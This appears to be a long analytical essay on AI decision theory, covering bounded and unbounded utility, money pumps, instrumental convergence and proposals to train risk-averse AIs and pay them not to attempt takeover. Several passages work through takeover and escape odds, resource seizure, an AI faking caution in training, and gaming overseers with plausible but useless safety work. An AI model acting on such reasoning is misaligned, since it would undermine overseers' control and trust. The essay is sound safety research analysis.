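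An agent that pursues only outcomes may be easier to train, because outcomes are often easier to grade than actions. A trading firm knows its profit every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. The author suggests a way to train a constrained agent for, on a naive estimate, roughly twice the cost at most. Developers would train a profit-seeker, then train a second system to imitate it except where it would break the rules. This is expensive but not impossible, although it doesn't help if the profit-seeker is dangerous enough to do harm before anyone can copy it.

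MONA is a training method that rewards an agent for its current step and adds an overseer's feedback on its actions, rather than rewarding it for everything that happens later. It is meant to stop the agent from spending several steps setting up a way to cheat. But an overseer may struggle to judge some actions, and a very capable system might break a rule like "don't fool us" without anyone noticing.

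**Competitiveness.** The author expects many customers to prefer constrained agents. Employers don't usually let a subordinate break rules whenever the subordinate thinks it best, even if they share the same values, because the subordinate might be wrong. AI companies also don't want to lose their digital resources to a malfunctioning agent. At roughly human level, a coding agent that cares only about the quality of its code needn't be any worse at coding as a result.

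These reasons weaken as systems grow more capable. People may want to give AI broader tasks and more authority, and companies that believe they are racing to build superintelligence may decide that constraints are too great a disadvantage. In the author's view, whether unconstrained agents would win after deployment depends on how far ahead of everyone else they are, how well society can defend itself and how closely people oversee AI companies.

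**AI research by AI.** A system that redesigns itself or builds a successor might drop its constraints because it regards them as artificial additions to its real goal. The author compares two kinds of constraint in people. Someone who has to ask a colleague for permission may happily do without that rule, but feel that wanting to be kind to their partner is part of who they are. A constraint of the second kind could survive reflection because the agent wouldn't want to remove it.

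Coherence doesn't distinguish between these cases either. An agent that values obeying the law for its own sake can be just as coherent as one that obeys only while someone is watching, and the two may behave identically in every test. The author thinks behavioural tests are good enough for current language models but won't be for much more advanced systems. For those, researchers would ideally be able to examine the system's internals to see what it cares about.

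## Unbounded utility and infinite gambles

Gustafsson's four axioms allow an agent like the linear one, which values every unit equally without limit. But the axioms cover only prospects with finitely many possible outcomes. When an agent must also rank prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes, exploitation arguments count against unbounded utility functions, which is the opposite of what step 5 needs.

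### A ticket better than any of its prizes

Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If the first heads comes on toss n, the holder of a ticket gets a prize worth 2ⁿ units of utility. The chance of that is 1/2ⁿ, so the expected utility of the ticket is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

which grows without limit. This is the St. Petersburg game.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows why the ticket causes trouble without adding up an infinite sum. In its example, a woman called Lin values every dollar equally. A limited version of the ticket pays nothing if heads hasn't come up by toss n, so it has finitely many outcomes and an expected value of exactly $n. The full ticket never does worse than this one and sometimes does better, so Lin prefers it to $n, whatever n is. Since every prize is a finite sum of money, she prefers the ticket to any prize it could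 pay. This can't happen when a gamble has finitely many outcomes, because its expected value is an average of its prizes and can't be higher than the largest one.

Giving the ticket an infinite value doesn't help. If Lin had something better than any finite sum, such as true love, she would certainly lose by swapping it for the ticket, which always pays a finite sum. So nothing she could have for certain is exactly as good as the ticket.

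Lin's tastes are unusual, but any utility function without an upper limit has the same problem. An agent whose utility is the natural logarithm of its money would value Lin's ticket at only $4, but a trader can recreate the problem by making the prizes grow faster. If they are about $7, $55, $3,000, $9 million and so on, their logarithms are 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the agent prefers the new ticket to any of its prizes.

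### Paying not to hear the result

Suppose Lin has a ticket, A, and someone has already tossed the coin. A trader is about to tell her what she won and then offer her a new ticket, B, which depends on a different coin, in exchange for her winnings and a $100 fee. She will accept the trade no matter how much she has won, because a new ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum.

This is a bad deal, since B offers the same chances as A and costs $100. It isn't yet a sure loss, because the second coin might lead to a bigger prize. Russell and Isaacs complete the pump by letting Lin pay $50 at the start to avoid the meeting.

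| Plan | What Lin ends up with |
|---|---|
| Pay to avoid the meeting | Ticket A, minus $50 |
| Hear the result, then swap | Ticket B, minus $100 |
| Hear the result, then keep her winnings | Ticket A |

Lin can foresee that she would swap if she heard the result, and she prefers A minus $50 to B minus $100. So, like the ambiguity-averse agent with the two urns, she pays to avoid the information. Yet if she had heard the result and kept her winnings, she would have been $50 richer however the two coins landed.

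This pump shares the premises of the earlier ones and also assumes that Lin can rank prospects with infinitely many outcomes, and that she prefers a prospect that never does worse than another and sometimes does better. It assumes too that tickets with the same chances are equally good, but it doesn't need to, because if Lin preferred B, the trader could start her off with B and offer her A.

An agent with a bounded utility function avoids this money pump because the ticket's expected utility is an average of the prizes' utilities, so at least one prize must be at least as good as the ticket. For example, the tapering agent's utility for x units is 1 − exp(−x/5). If the ticket pays 2, 4, 8 units and so on, its expected utility is about 0.52, the same as 3.7 units for certain. An agent that wins 2 units will pay a small fee to swap them for a fresh ticket, but if it wins 4 or more, it will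 keep them. Learning the result helps it make that choice, so it has no reason to pay to avoid learning it.

### McGee's bets

In 1999 the philosopher Vann McGee built a sure loss out of infinitely many bets, each of them favourable. *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* outlines the argument, and Yudkowsky's essay *Trust in Bayes* gives some of the stakes. This time the coin is tossed until it lands tails, and each bet depends on when that happens:

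| First tails | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | −1 | | | | −1 |
| Toss 2 | +3 | −4 | | | −1 |
| Toss 3 | | +9 | −10 | | −1 |
| Toss 4 | | | +21 | −22 | −1 |

The first bet has an expected gain of ¾ − ½ = ¼. The second has an expected gain of ⅛, the third 1/16, and so on. An agent that takes every favourable bet will take them all, and then it loses 1 unit no matter when the first tails comes up.

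The argument works only against unbounded utility because the stakes have to keep growing. If the agent's utility could rise by at most 1,000 units, the trader would have to stop before the ninth bet, which requires a prize of 1,533. An agent that takes a finite number of bets also isn't certain to lose. If it takes the first ten, it will almost certainly lose 1 unit, but it has about one chance in 2,000 of winning 3,069.

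McGee's extra assumption is that an agent should accept infinitely many bets together if each is favourable. This is easy to doubt, because the expected gains total +½ when added bet by bet but −1 when added toss by toss. A commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* compared this to the sum −1 + 2 − 3 + 4 − …, which seems to go to plus or minus infinity depending on how you group the terms. Mathematicians accept that some sums have no value, rather than concluding that there must be a largest number.

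### Savage's seventh postulate

Savage's theorem leads to bounded utility without any bets. As Pawitan and Lee (2021) explain in *On rereading Savage*, Savage's first six postulates give a utility function that works for choices with finitely many possible consequences. He added a seventh to cover choices with infinitely many. It requires that if one option is at least as good as every possible consequence of a second option, it is at least as good as the second option, and likewise for "at least as bad". For example, if you prefer a holiday to every prize in a raffle, you should prefer the holiday to a raffle ticket.

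Comparing two St. Petersburg tickets shows how this rules out unbounded utility. The second ticket is the same as the first, except that its lowest prize is 3 units instead of 2. The first ticket is better than every prize the second can pay, so by the seventh postulate it must be at least as good as the second ticket. But the second ticket pays more half the time and the same otherwise, so it must be better than the first, which is a contradiction. If utility has an upper limit, no such ticket can exist, and the contradiction does not arise.

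Savage's seventh postulate bounds utility only in combination with other assumptions. Savage also requires the agent to rank every possible way of assigning consequences to states of the world, however strange. Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, points out that boundedness depends on this requirement and on the agent giving nonzero probability to infinitely many mutually exclusive events. Cassese derives a version of expected utility that allows unbounded utility for agents that rank fewer options.

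### The sure-thing principle with infinitely many cases

Savage assumes his postulates, but Russell and Isaacs argue for a closely related principle, the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Under the ordinary sure-thing principle, if you would choose the same way whatever you learned in answer to a question, you should choose that way now. That principle applies to questions with finitely many possible answers. The countable version extends it to questions whose possible answers form an infinite list, such as which toss of a coin first lands heads.

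Lin can't follow the extended principle. She would prefer B whatever she learned about A's coin, and A whatever she learned about B's coin, so the principle requires her to prefer each to the other now.

Russell and Isaacs argue that the usual case for the finite principle supports the infinite one equally well. People who violate either principle can end up with a dominated strategy after learning something new, and can have reason to pay to avoid information. They may also reject good advice. Suppose a friend who shares Lin's values has seen how B's coin landed and can only tell her whether to trade. Lin would rather commit to trading than follow the friend's advice. Questions with infinitely many answers are also ordinary. For example, before you look out of the window, you don't have a finite list of everything you might see.

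They then work out which preferences satisfy the matching version of independence, which covers mixtures of infinitely many prospects. Assuming completeness and transitivity, these are the preferences that satisfy ordinary independence and a condition they call Limitedness, which rules out any endless sequence of prospects where each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from a fixed baseline.

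This isn't quite the same as having a bounded utility function. Without continuity, some things can be infinitely better than others. An agent could give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. It couldn't give each day absolute priority over the day before, because then no day would have the highest priority. Continuity puts everything on a single scale, and Limitedness makes that scale bounded. So the four finite axioms and the infinite version of independence together imply bounded utility.

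Russell and Isaacs aren't sure what to make of their result. McGee had objected that if your utility is bounded, you must prefer a Snickers bar today to a thousand years of bliss that starts far enough in the future. They also discuss Methuselah, who would pay a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, if the extra life were long enough. They find the Snickers preference weird and Methuselah's preferences fine, even though Methuselah can be money-pumped in the same way as Lin.

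### Keeping the theory finite

One way to keep unbounded utility is to deny that an agent needs to rank infinite prospects. The post *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities* proves that unbounded utility conflicts with other plausible conditions, but grants that someone could reject its starting assumption that the agent has preferences over every possible probability distribution. On this view, the linear agent is still coherent wherever the theory applies. The drawback is that the theory gives no guidance when an agent can't list everything that might happen.

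A milder restriction allows infinite prospects as long as their expected utility is finite. Another commenter on *Uncommon Utilitarianism #3* imagines an agent that gets 1 unit of utility for each planet in the universe and thinks the chance of exactly n planets is 1/2ⁿ. Its utility has no upper limit, but its expected utility is 2. This agent would make ordinary choices without difficulty, and it would think a trader who promised it a billion planets was very unlikely to deliver them.

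### Blaming infinity

Other philosophers accept the infinite cases but deny that they count against unbounded utility. In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) conclude that Dutch-book arguments have no force in infinite cases, and take this as evidence that reasonable utility functions may be unbounded.

In one puzzle, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. She can eat any finite number safely, but if she takes infinitely many, God will expel her from Eden. Taking any one piece does no harm, whatever she does with the others, but if she follows that reasoning for every piece, she takes them all and is expelled. The puzzle doesn't require unbounded utility, since there is only one apple. Yudkowsky makes the same point with money. An agent whose utility can't go above $1 could swap 50 cents for 75 cents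 tomorrow, then swap that for 87.5 cents the day after, and keep waiting forever. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* gives a general account of such cases, in which agents are open to a money pump even though their preferences have no obvious defect.

This is a good reply to McGee. However many of his bets an agent plans to take, adding one more would improve the plan, so there is no best plan and we can hardly blame the agent for not choosing one. But Russell and Isaacs point out that Lin's case is different. She makes at most two choices, and no other plan dominates her plan to hear the result and keep her winnings.

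Arntzenius and his co-authors have a second defence, which does apply to Lin. If an agent can't bind its later self, its losses may come from that inability rather than from irrational choices. Russell and Isaacs reply that this has nothing to do with infinity and would also excuse the victims of finite pumps. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) shows that the defence has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, then argues against it. A defender of step 2 can't use this defence to save unbounded utility without weakening the case for the finite axioms.

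### Looking ahead and committing in advance

Gustafsson has another answer to infinite series of trades. Suppose a trader offers an agent $1, then $2 instead, then $3, and so on without end. The agent can stop at any point and keep the money, but if it never stops, it has to give everything back and pay an extra dollar. Each offer looks better than the last, so rationality might seem to require the agent to accept them all and lose a dollar.

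Gustafsson shows that rationality can't require the agent to accept every offer. If it did, the agent could foresee at the first offer that it would accept all the later ones too. It would then lose a dollar by accepting and nothing by refusing, so it should refuse, which contradicts the assumption. He only sketches an alternative, suggesting that the agent might keep what it started with because any later stopping point would be arbitrary. The agent would then miss a sure gain, so he counts only exploitation, not missed gains, as a sign of irrationality.

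Foresight also protects an agent that meets McGee's bets one at a time, since the agent can see where accepting them all would lead. It doesn't protect Lin, who pays the $50 *because* she looks ahead and sees that she would swap.

Lin could protect herself by deciding in advance to keep her winnings. Russell and Isaacs regard this as giving up, because decision theory would then guide only her choice of a plan. Gustafsson's objection to resolute choice also applies, because if Lin learns that she has won $16, she has to turn down a fresh ticket that she prefers. But if the question is what an AI will do, a rule against swapping settled prizes for fresh tickets would stop this pump and leave the AI's utility unbounded.

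### Could an AI meet such a trader?

No trader has unlimited funds. Suppose a trader can pay at most 2⁴⁰ units, about a trillion, and pays that much if heads takes longer than 40 tosses. His ticket is worth only 41 units to the linear agent. Even if he paid in atoms and owned all of the roughly 10⁸⁰ in the observable universe, the ticket would be worth only about 267 atoms. The agent would keep any prize worth more than the ticket, so the pump would fail.

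An AI might not be certain that funds are limited. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that present physics is wrong and the trader can pay any prize. A trillionth of 1 + 1 + 1 + … still grows without limit, so the linear agent again values the ticket above any prize. It would give up everything it had for a ticket that was almost certainly worthless. A swindler could exploit this without owning a real ticket, because the agent only has to think it possible that the trader can pay.

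The swindler doesn't need infinitely many prizes. In a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, a stranger demands $5 and backs the demand with an enormous threat. A promise works the same way. If an agent never puts the chance that the stranger is honest below one in 10²⁰, he can promise 10²¹ units of utility, which adds at least 10 units to the expected value of paying. He gets nothing if the agent's trust falls faster than his promises grow. An agent whose utility runs only from 0 to 1 can ignore any promise once it considers his honesty unlikely enough.

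Whether an unbounded agent has this problem therefore depends on its beliefs. It avoids the problem if the probability falls by more than half each time the possible prize doubles, and by a steady enough margin for the expected-utility sum to converge. The agent that counts planets has beliefs like this. A commenter objected that such beliefs require a strange prejudice against large numbers, since a simple hypothesis can still involve an enormous quantity.

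Real losses to swindlers could push an AI to change, but not necessarily towards bounded utility. It could instead stop believing extravagant promises or start ignoring very small probabilities. Ignoring them can violate the independence axiom, but a developer who wanted to stop the losses might not care.

### Bounded, but on the scale of a galaxy

Requiring an agent to be unexploitable across every infinite prospect it could consider favours bounded utility. A money-pump argument for a utility function with no upper limit therefore faces a problem by its own standard.

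An AI that avoids this pump can still want a vast amount of resources. Suppose an AI wants stars and has the tapering agent's utility function, but with the 5 replaced by 100 billion, roughly the number of stars in our galaxy. A St. Petersburg ticket that paid in stars would be worth about 37 stars to it, so it would keep a prize of 64 stars, and Lin's trader couldn't pump it. Yet after its first billion stars, it would still value the next one 99% as much as the first.

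## Other routes from a modest goal to large-scale expansion

An AI that wants a hundred billion stars has a bounded but enormous goal. An agent with a modest goal, such as keeping one particular house standing, might also expand, because land, money and computing power could help it protect the house. This is an example of what philosophers call instrumental convergence, the idea that certain things are useful for a very wide range of goals. Omohundro's acquisition drive, a tendency to gather resources, is another example. According to *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), instrumental convergence would let us predict some of what an agent will pursue even if we knew nothing about what it values for its own sake.

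But an agent won't necessarily choose something just because it would be useful. *Instrumental Convergence?* imagines an agent called Sia with randomly selected desires, and concludes that we shouldn't think her more likely than not to make choices that promote her survival or gain her resources, though it finds three ways in which rationality biases her choices. Training doesn't pick desires at random, so real systems may be more predictable than Sia. Predictions about them then depend on facts about their goals, abilities and surroundings.

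### Making sure of one house

Suppose the agent gets 1 unit of utility if the house survives and none otherwise, and the house has a 0.999 chance of surviving. With enough guards, money and land, the agent could raise that chance to 0.9999. The agent would gain nothing from a second house, but it would still prefer the extra security.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom made this argument about an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, the agent could use more resources to check that there really were 32, and then check again. Each check would add less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as nothing else had a higher expected utility. Bostrom limited the argument to cases where acquiring the resources has no relevant downside for the agent. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of his later book, makes the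 stronger claim that an agent that wants ten paperclips will "always" find more certainty worth pursuing.

The risk of seizing resources makes a large difference. If the agent tries, it may start a fight in which the house burns down. If the chance of that is q, the house survives with probability (1 − q) × 0.9999.

| Risk of losing the house in the attempt | Chance it survives if the agent tries | Chance it survives otherwise | Choice |
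|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.990 | 0.999 | Decline |
| 0.1% | 0.9989 | 0.999 | Decline |
| 0.01% | 0.9998 | 0.999 | Accept |

The agent breaks even at a risk of about 0.09%. Even if the extra resources made the house perfectly safe, it wouldn't accept a risk above 0.1%, because that is all the danger the house faces without them. An agent that already has nearly everything it wants is therefore very cautious. But a system powerful enough to seize resources with almost no chance of failure would go ahead, so this route to expansion depends on the agent's power and on how little it loses by trying.

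A drawback can limit an agent's checking even if it poses no danger. Suppose each round of checks removes nine-tenths of the remaining doubt, but the agent slightly dislikes using electricity, so each round lowers its utility by 0.0001. The first round's benefit is 0.0009, so it is worth doing. The second round's benefit is only 0.00009, which is less than the 0.0001 loss, so the agent stops.

The calculation changes if the house has to last. Suppose the agent wants it to stand for a thousand years, and its chance of surviving each year is 0.999 without more resources and 0.9999 with them. The chance that it lasts the full thousand years is then about 37% without the resources and about 90% with them. The agent would now accept up to a 59% risk of losing the house in an attempt to get them. It still wants only one house and its utility is still bounded, but the longer time span has made a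 dangerous expansion worthwhile.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a modest goal can lead to large-scale expansion if it has no end date. An AI that wants to defend even one thing until the end of time, they say, will prefer to spend the universe's resources on defences, in case distant aliens arrive millions of years from now. Even an AI that only wanted to paint a particular car red could spend extra energy confirming the colour and making sure nobody ever painted it blue.

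Bostrom argued that an agent may keep expanding even if it discounts future resources exponentially. The speed of light limits how fast the agent can spread, so its holdings can't grow fast enough to offset the discount, but the resources it would use for later expansion are discounted at the same rate. At 10% a year, a resource gained a century from now counts for about one fourteen-thousandth of its full value today, and so does the probe the agent would send to get it. This argument works for an agent that builds later probes from later resources. It doesn't work for a goal with a fixed deadline, such as the trading program's goal, which ends at five o'clock.

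### One insatiable goal among many

A trained system may have many goals, and most of them may be easy to satisfy. Yudkowsky and Soares compare such goals to people's need for oxygen. A diver whose equipment fails will fight to reach the surface, but won't then stockpile oxygen canisters. The same diver may also want to make the world better, and that wish has no obvious stopping point. In the supplement, they argue that a satiable goal and an insatiable one together make an insatiable set, so one unsatisfied goal is enough for an AI to want all the resources its other goals leave over.

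Suppose an AI has three goals that each need 4 units of some resource, and it values each of those 12 units at 100. It can also turn each further unit into a paperclip, which it values at 0.01 no matter how many it already has. If it gets 1,000,012 units, it will spend 12 on the first three goals and turn the other million into paperclips. Nearly all of the resource goes to paperclips, although the AI values each unit spent on them one ten-thousandth as much as a unit spent on the other goals.

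This only shows what the AI does with free resources. Suppose instead that it could risk all 12 of its units, worth 1,200 to it, to try to seize a billion more. Success would be worth about 10 million, so it would try if its chance of success were better than about one in 8,300. If the total value of paperclips could never exceed 10, success would be worth at most 1,210, and it would need a chance of more than 99%. Yudkowsky and Soares write that one "not-perfectly-satisfied preference" is enough. That may be true of unclaimed resources, but the AI would take large risks only if its goal's value kept growing with more resources.

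They also argue that the messier an AI's goals are, the likelier it is that at least one will be hard to satisfy. If an AI had 100 goals and each had an independent 1% chance of being insatiable, there would be a 63% chance that at least one was. But having many goals also makes it likelier that at least one counts against expansion, such as respect for other people's property. The outcome then depends on how strong those restraining goals are. Yudkowsky and Soares's example of chimpanzees is a good reason not to rely on weak ones. Many people care about chimpanzees, but chimpanzees are endangered because people also want land and wood. A rule against seizing property would have to outweigh everything the AI could gain for its insatiable goal by breaking the rule, as Barrington's absolute prohibitions are meant to do.

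### Lazy agents and hard-working servants

Developers might try to keep an AI from pushing its goals very far by building it to satisfice, which means accepting any option that is good enough rather than looking for the best one. Yudkowsky and Soares object in *Can we just make it lazy?* that a lazy AI of this kind might build a hard-working one to do its job.

Suppose such an AI has to obtain 4 units by Friday. It could earn them itself, or it could build a second AI that would deliver 4 units and then keep gathering resources forever. Both plans meet the target, so a satisficer has no reason to reject the second, particularly if it is less work. The AI might even remove its own preference for low effort if doing so took little enough effort.

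This objection assumes that building the second AI is easy and that the first doesn't care what happens afterwards. But an agent that maximizes a capped utility function would earn its 4 units itself if that were safer than building a second AI with even a 1% chance of taking them. It would reject a perfectly reliable second AI only if it also had some dislike of side effects.

In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, Yudkowsky and Soares consider training an AI to dislike doing too much. Developers could create practice problems that penalize it for working harder than a task requires, though this would be expensive and make the product less profitable. Even if governments cooperated, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the result would be a superficial fix that wouldn't last as the AI became capable enough to cure cancer. Their main reason is that pushing the world in some direction is a simpler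 and more stable way to plan than pushing only a little and not building anything that pushes harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of research so far.

### From three tidy rooms to tidiness everywhere

An AI might also simplify its goals by reflecting on them. In what Ngo calls "value systematization", an agent reinterprets its separate values as cases of a simpler and broader one. People sometimes do this. Someone who hates seeing dogs mistreated may decide that their real objection is to suffering, and start to worry about animals they will never meet.

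A cleaning robot might learn to care about keeping three rooms tidy: an office, a hospital ward and a workshop. It gets one point for each tidy room, so its utility runs from 0 to 3. After thinking about what the rooms have in common, it might adopt the goal of making rooms tidy, with one point for every tidy room anywhere. The new goal is shorter to state but much wider in scope, and pursuing it might take enormous resources.

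Avoiding exploitation can't be the reason for this change, because the robot's original goal already satisfied all four axioms and no money pump worked on it. The change can make the robot worse off by its original standard, since it would now let the ward become untidy if that allowed it to tidy two rooms in another city. A robot concerned only with avoiding such losses would have kept its old goal, and Omohundro expected self-improving systems to protect their goals in this way.

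Something else has to make the robot prefer the simpler goal. Training might favour simpler internal structures, or the robot might dislike arbitrary distinctions, such as caring only about those three rooms. Neither explanation determines how broad the new goal will be. "Tidy the room you are in" and "tidy rooms when their owners ask" also cover the office, the ward and the workshop, but neither would send the robot to another city.

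The robot would also have to trust its new principle more than the cases it started with. Many people instead give up a sweeping moral rule when following it would mean doing something that seems terrible.

### Competition between modest and expanding systems

Even if most AI systems stayed modest, the few that didn't could end up with most of the resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky explains why we shouldn't expect every superintelligence to stop at a few gigawatts of sunlight. One answer, which he calls shallow, is that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another. He adds that Elon Musk kept working, even though some people stop once they have earned a million dollars.

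Suppose ten AI systems start with one unit of resources each. Nine are content with that, and the tenth doubles its holdings every year. After ten years the tenth has 1,024 of the 1,033 units, or 99%, although none of the systems has changed its goal. So large-scale expansion can happen even if a typical AI doesn't want more, as long as somebody builds one that does and nobody stops it. If the other nine systems or their owners can shut the tenth down early, say when it has 8 units, they can prevent the expansion.

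Markets may also reward a different kind of expansion, in which an AI spreads without having a goal of spreading. A navigation app runs on millions of phones because people install it. Similarly, an AI that does excellent work and wants very little could become common because companies keep copying it. Yudkowsky and Soares are right that customers won't want an AI that is lazy about their requests, but an AI can work hard on a request without wanting resources for itself.

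### Paying an AI not to gamble

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by Thornley and the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a defence for cases where training gives an AI the wrong goal. Developers would train it to value resources with steeply diminishing returns, and then pay it to cooperate. The proposed utility function is

u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of payments it expects later. This is the tapering agent's function with 100 in place of 5, so the AI would choose $40 for certain over a coin toss for $100.

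Suppose an AI wants paperclips and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it fails, it gets nothing. If developers also offer it nothing for cooperating, it has nothing to lose by trying. An AI that valued resources linearly would want more than half the universe to give up the attempt, and it might not believe anyone who promised that much.

For the risk-averse AI, taking over the universe is worth almost exactly 1, so the attempt is worth 0.5. If it thinks the developers are 51% likely to pay what they promise, it cooperates when 0.51 × u(x) exceeds 0.5. That requires an offer of about $394, or roughly 10 cents a day if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year. If it were 99% sure of payment, about $70 would be enough. But if it thought payment was no more likely than a successful takeover, no offer would work.

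A guaranteed salary worth $800 would give the AI a utility of 0.9997, so it would rebel only if its chance of success were above 99.97%. As in the house calculation, Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might be confident enough to rebel. It hopes that weaker systems, or the same system earlier in training, would accept payment to reveal their real goals and help make later systems safe. Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* similarly proposes that developers should usually satisfy an AI's unintended preferences when this takes few resources and the AI isn't caught behaving dangerously, because refusing would needlessly create an adversary.

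The AI could be less cautious than this. If 0.000001 replaced 0.01 in the formula, the AI would be nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, but an offer of about $3.94 million would still stop it from attempting a takeover at the same odds. Too much caution would cause a different problem, because an AI that valued $10 almost as much as any larger sum would rather try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than take a 51% chance of $394.

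### Training an AI to be risk-averse

Some of the methods that Thornley and MacAskill suggest are already common, such as describing the desired behaviour in training documents or training the AI to answer hypothetical questions cautiously. They also suggest Resource Lottery Training, which uses real money. Developers offer the AI a choice, such as $4 for certain or a coin toss for $10, and train it towards the option the formula favours. They run the lottery it chose and let it spend the winnings, subject to safety checks.

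Another method is to pay the AI for its ordinary training tasks. For example, if each task gives a score r from 0 to 1, developers could pay −100 × ln(1 − r/10) dollars. A perfect score would earn about $10.54 and a score of one half about $5.13. If the AI starts with no money, this payment gives it a utility of r/10, so the plan with the highest expected score also has the highest expected utility. The developers don't need to know how much money the AI already has, because an AI with this kind of utility function makes the same choices between gambles at any level of wealth.

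Thornley and MacAskill think risk aversion is an easier target than a goal like following instructions. It can be hard to tell whether an AI has followed instructions while writing a million lines of code, but anyone with a calculator can check which lottery it should have chosen. Developers can also make an AI cautious even if they fail to give it the goal they wanted, and a cautious paperclip maximizer will still accept payment. In an experiment they cite, 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles and describe itself as risk-averse.

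Critics replied that a capable AI with other plans could pretend to be cautious during training. Thornley and MacAskill answer that an AI might learn risk aversion quickly enough to acquire it in training before it understands its situation well enough to pretend. This is possible, but an AI's choices in a few small lotteries are weak evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to seize power.

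### Threats and catastrophes

An AI that is desperate to avoid ending up with nothing might be easy to threaten. One critic imagined a foreign power telling the AI that it would lose its data centres and everything it owned unless it secretly helped them. Thornley replied that the developers could make a more credible threat, since they can watch the AI closely and stop its salary, and that the foreign power's message might be one of the developers' own tests.

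The critic answered that this makes the developers a continuing danger to the AI. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that they wipe out its wealth by accident or for political reasons. Over fifty years, the risk is about 40%, so an escape with a 20% chance of failure might look safer. Thornley replied that the AI cares about roughly the next $400 and hardly at all about anything after that. At $10 a day it would get $400 in 40 days, and the risk from the developers over that time is only about 0.1%. This reply is convincing if the AI values money for its own sake, but less so if it wants money to protect a house for a thousand years.

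Another critic pointed out that several AI systems might become powerful around the same time, so waiting could be riskier than seizing power. If only the winner of an all-out war can protect what it values, small payments won't help. Thornley agreed that the AI's attitude to resources would then depend on how those resources changed its chance of winning. He thinks this situation is unlikely, because an AI that saw even a fairly small chance of using its payments to make a disaster less bad would become cautious again.

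The formula also makes an AI extremely averse to very bad outcomes. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI scores outcomes by the number of blue paperclips minus the number of red ones. It would give up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. It might therefore try to seize power to prevent such a disaster. Payment gives it another option, since making 394 blue paperclips would make the disaster only about a fiftieth as bad. The AI would prefer a 10.2% chance of this reduction to a 10% chance of preventing the disaster altogether.

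This is less reassuring when the AI cares about human welfare. Thornley and MacAskill warn that it might refuse a beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of a hellish future, or even try to drive humanity extinct to prevent that future. They therefore advise against combining this kind of risk aversion with an unconstrained goal of maximizing welfare, and prefer an AI that follows instructions within rules.

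### Would a cautious AI do useful work?

A risk-averse AI may keep working for a second $1,000 even if it gains little utility from it. Thornley and MacAskill argue that the AI's utility function describes its choices between gambles and doesn't determine how much effort it will make for another dollar. An AI can also be cautious with its own money but take risks with someone else's. Hedge funds already design bonuses to encourage this in traders.

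Paying a misaligned AI could even make it more useful. Suppose solving a safety problem would lower its chance of a successful takeover from 50% to 49%. An AI that valued resources linearly would want almost 2% of the universe for doing the work, but the risk-averse AI would do it for $1.99.

Research is harder to buy from an AI when nobody can properly check it. If developers pay the AI whenever its safety plan looks good, it has a reason to produce a plan that looks impressive but doesn't work. Critics worried that payment could only get work as good as the developers were able to judge. Thornley suggested paying a salary as long as the AI isn't caught misbehaving, plus a bonus years later if people have survived and can see that its work was good. The AI would then want people to survive and approve of its work, but it would have to trust them to pay long after they had stopped needing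 it.

Another critic questioned whether we should want risk-averse AIs. A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover early, fail, and leave much clearer evidence of danger than an AI that confesses for money. Thornley replied that people might dismiss even a failed attempt, and that an AI might need a better than 1% chance of success to think the attempt worthwhile. The critic still thought risk-averse AIs were probably better overall, with some risk-neutral ones for experiments.

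### Could an AI reason its way out?

A sophisticated AI might decide to stop preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe, because that preference seems foolish. Thornley and MacAskill reply that such preferences, like the tapering agent's, satisfy all four axioms, so money-pump arguments give the AI no reason to change them.

Another argument against caution is that an agent should accept good gambles if it will face enough of them, because the wins and losses will average out. This reasoning holds for some risk-averse agents, but not for an AI with this utility function. If it would reject each of a set of independent bets on its own, it would also reject the whole set.

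An AI could still abandon a modest goal for a simpler one. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to lose its restraint as it reflects, because they think pursuing a goal without limit is the simpler structure. Thornley and MacAskill think the difference in simplicity is slight, since a cautious AI and a reckless one could both care only about the number of paperclips and differ only in the shape of their utility curves. But a short formula may not correspond to a simple structure inside a neural network, and they admit that nobody can yet say which kind of AI would be simpler in the sense that matters for training.

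Forethought reports that, in early experiments, language models trained to be cautious about small gambles stayed cautious to a substantial but imperfect degree when the stakes became astronomical. Those gambles were test questions, and no experimenter can safely offer a model a real chance to take over the world.
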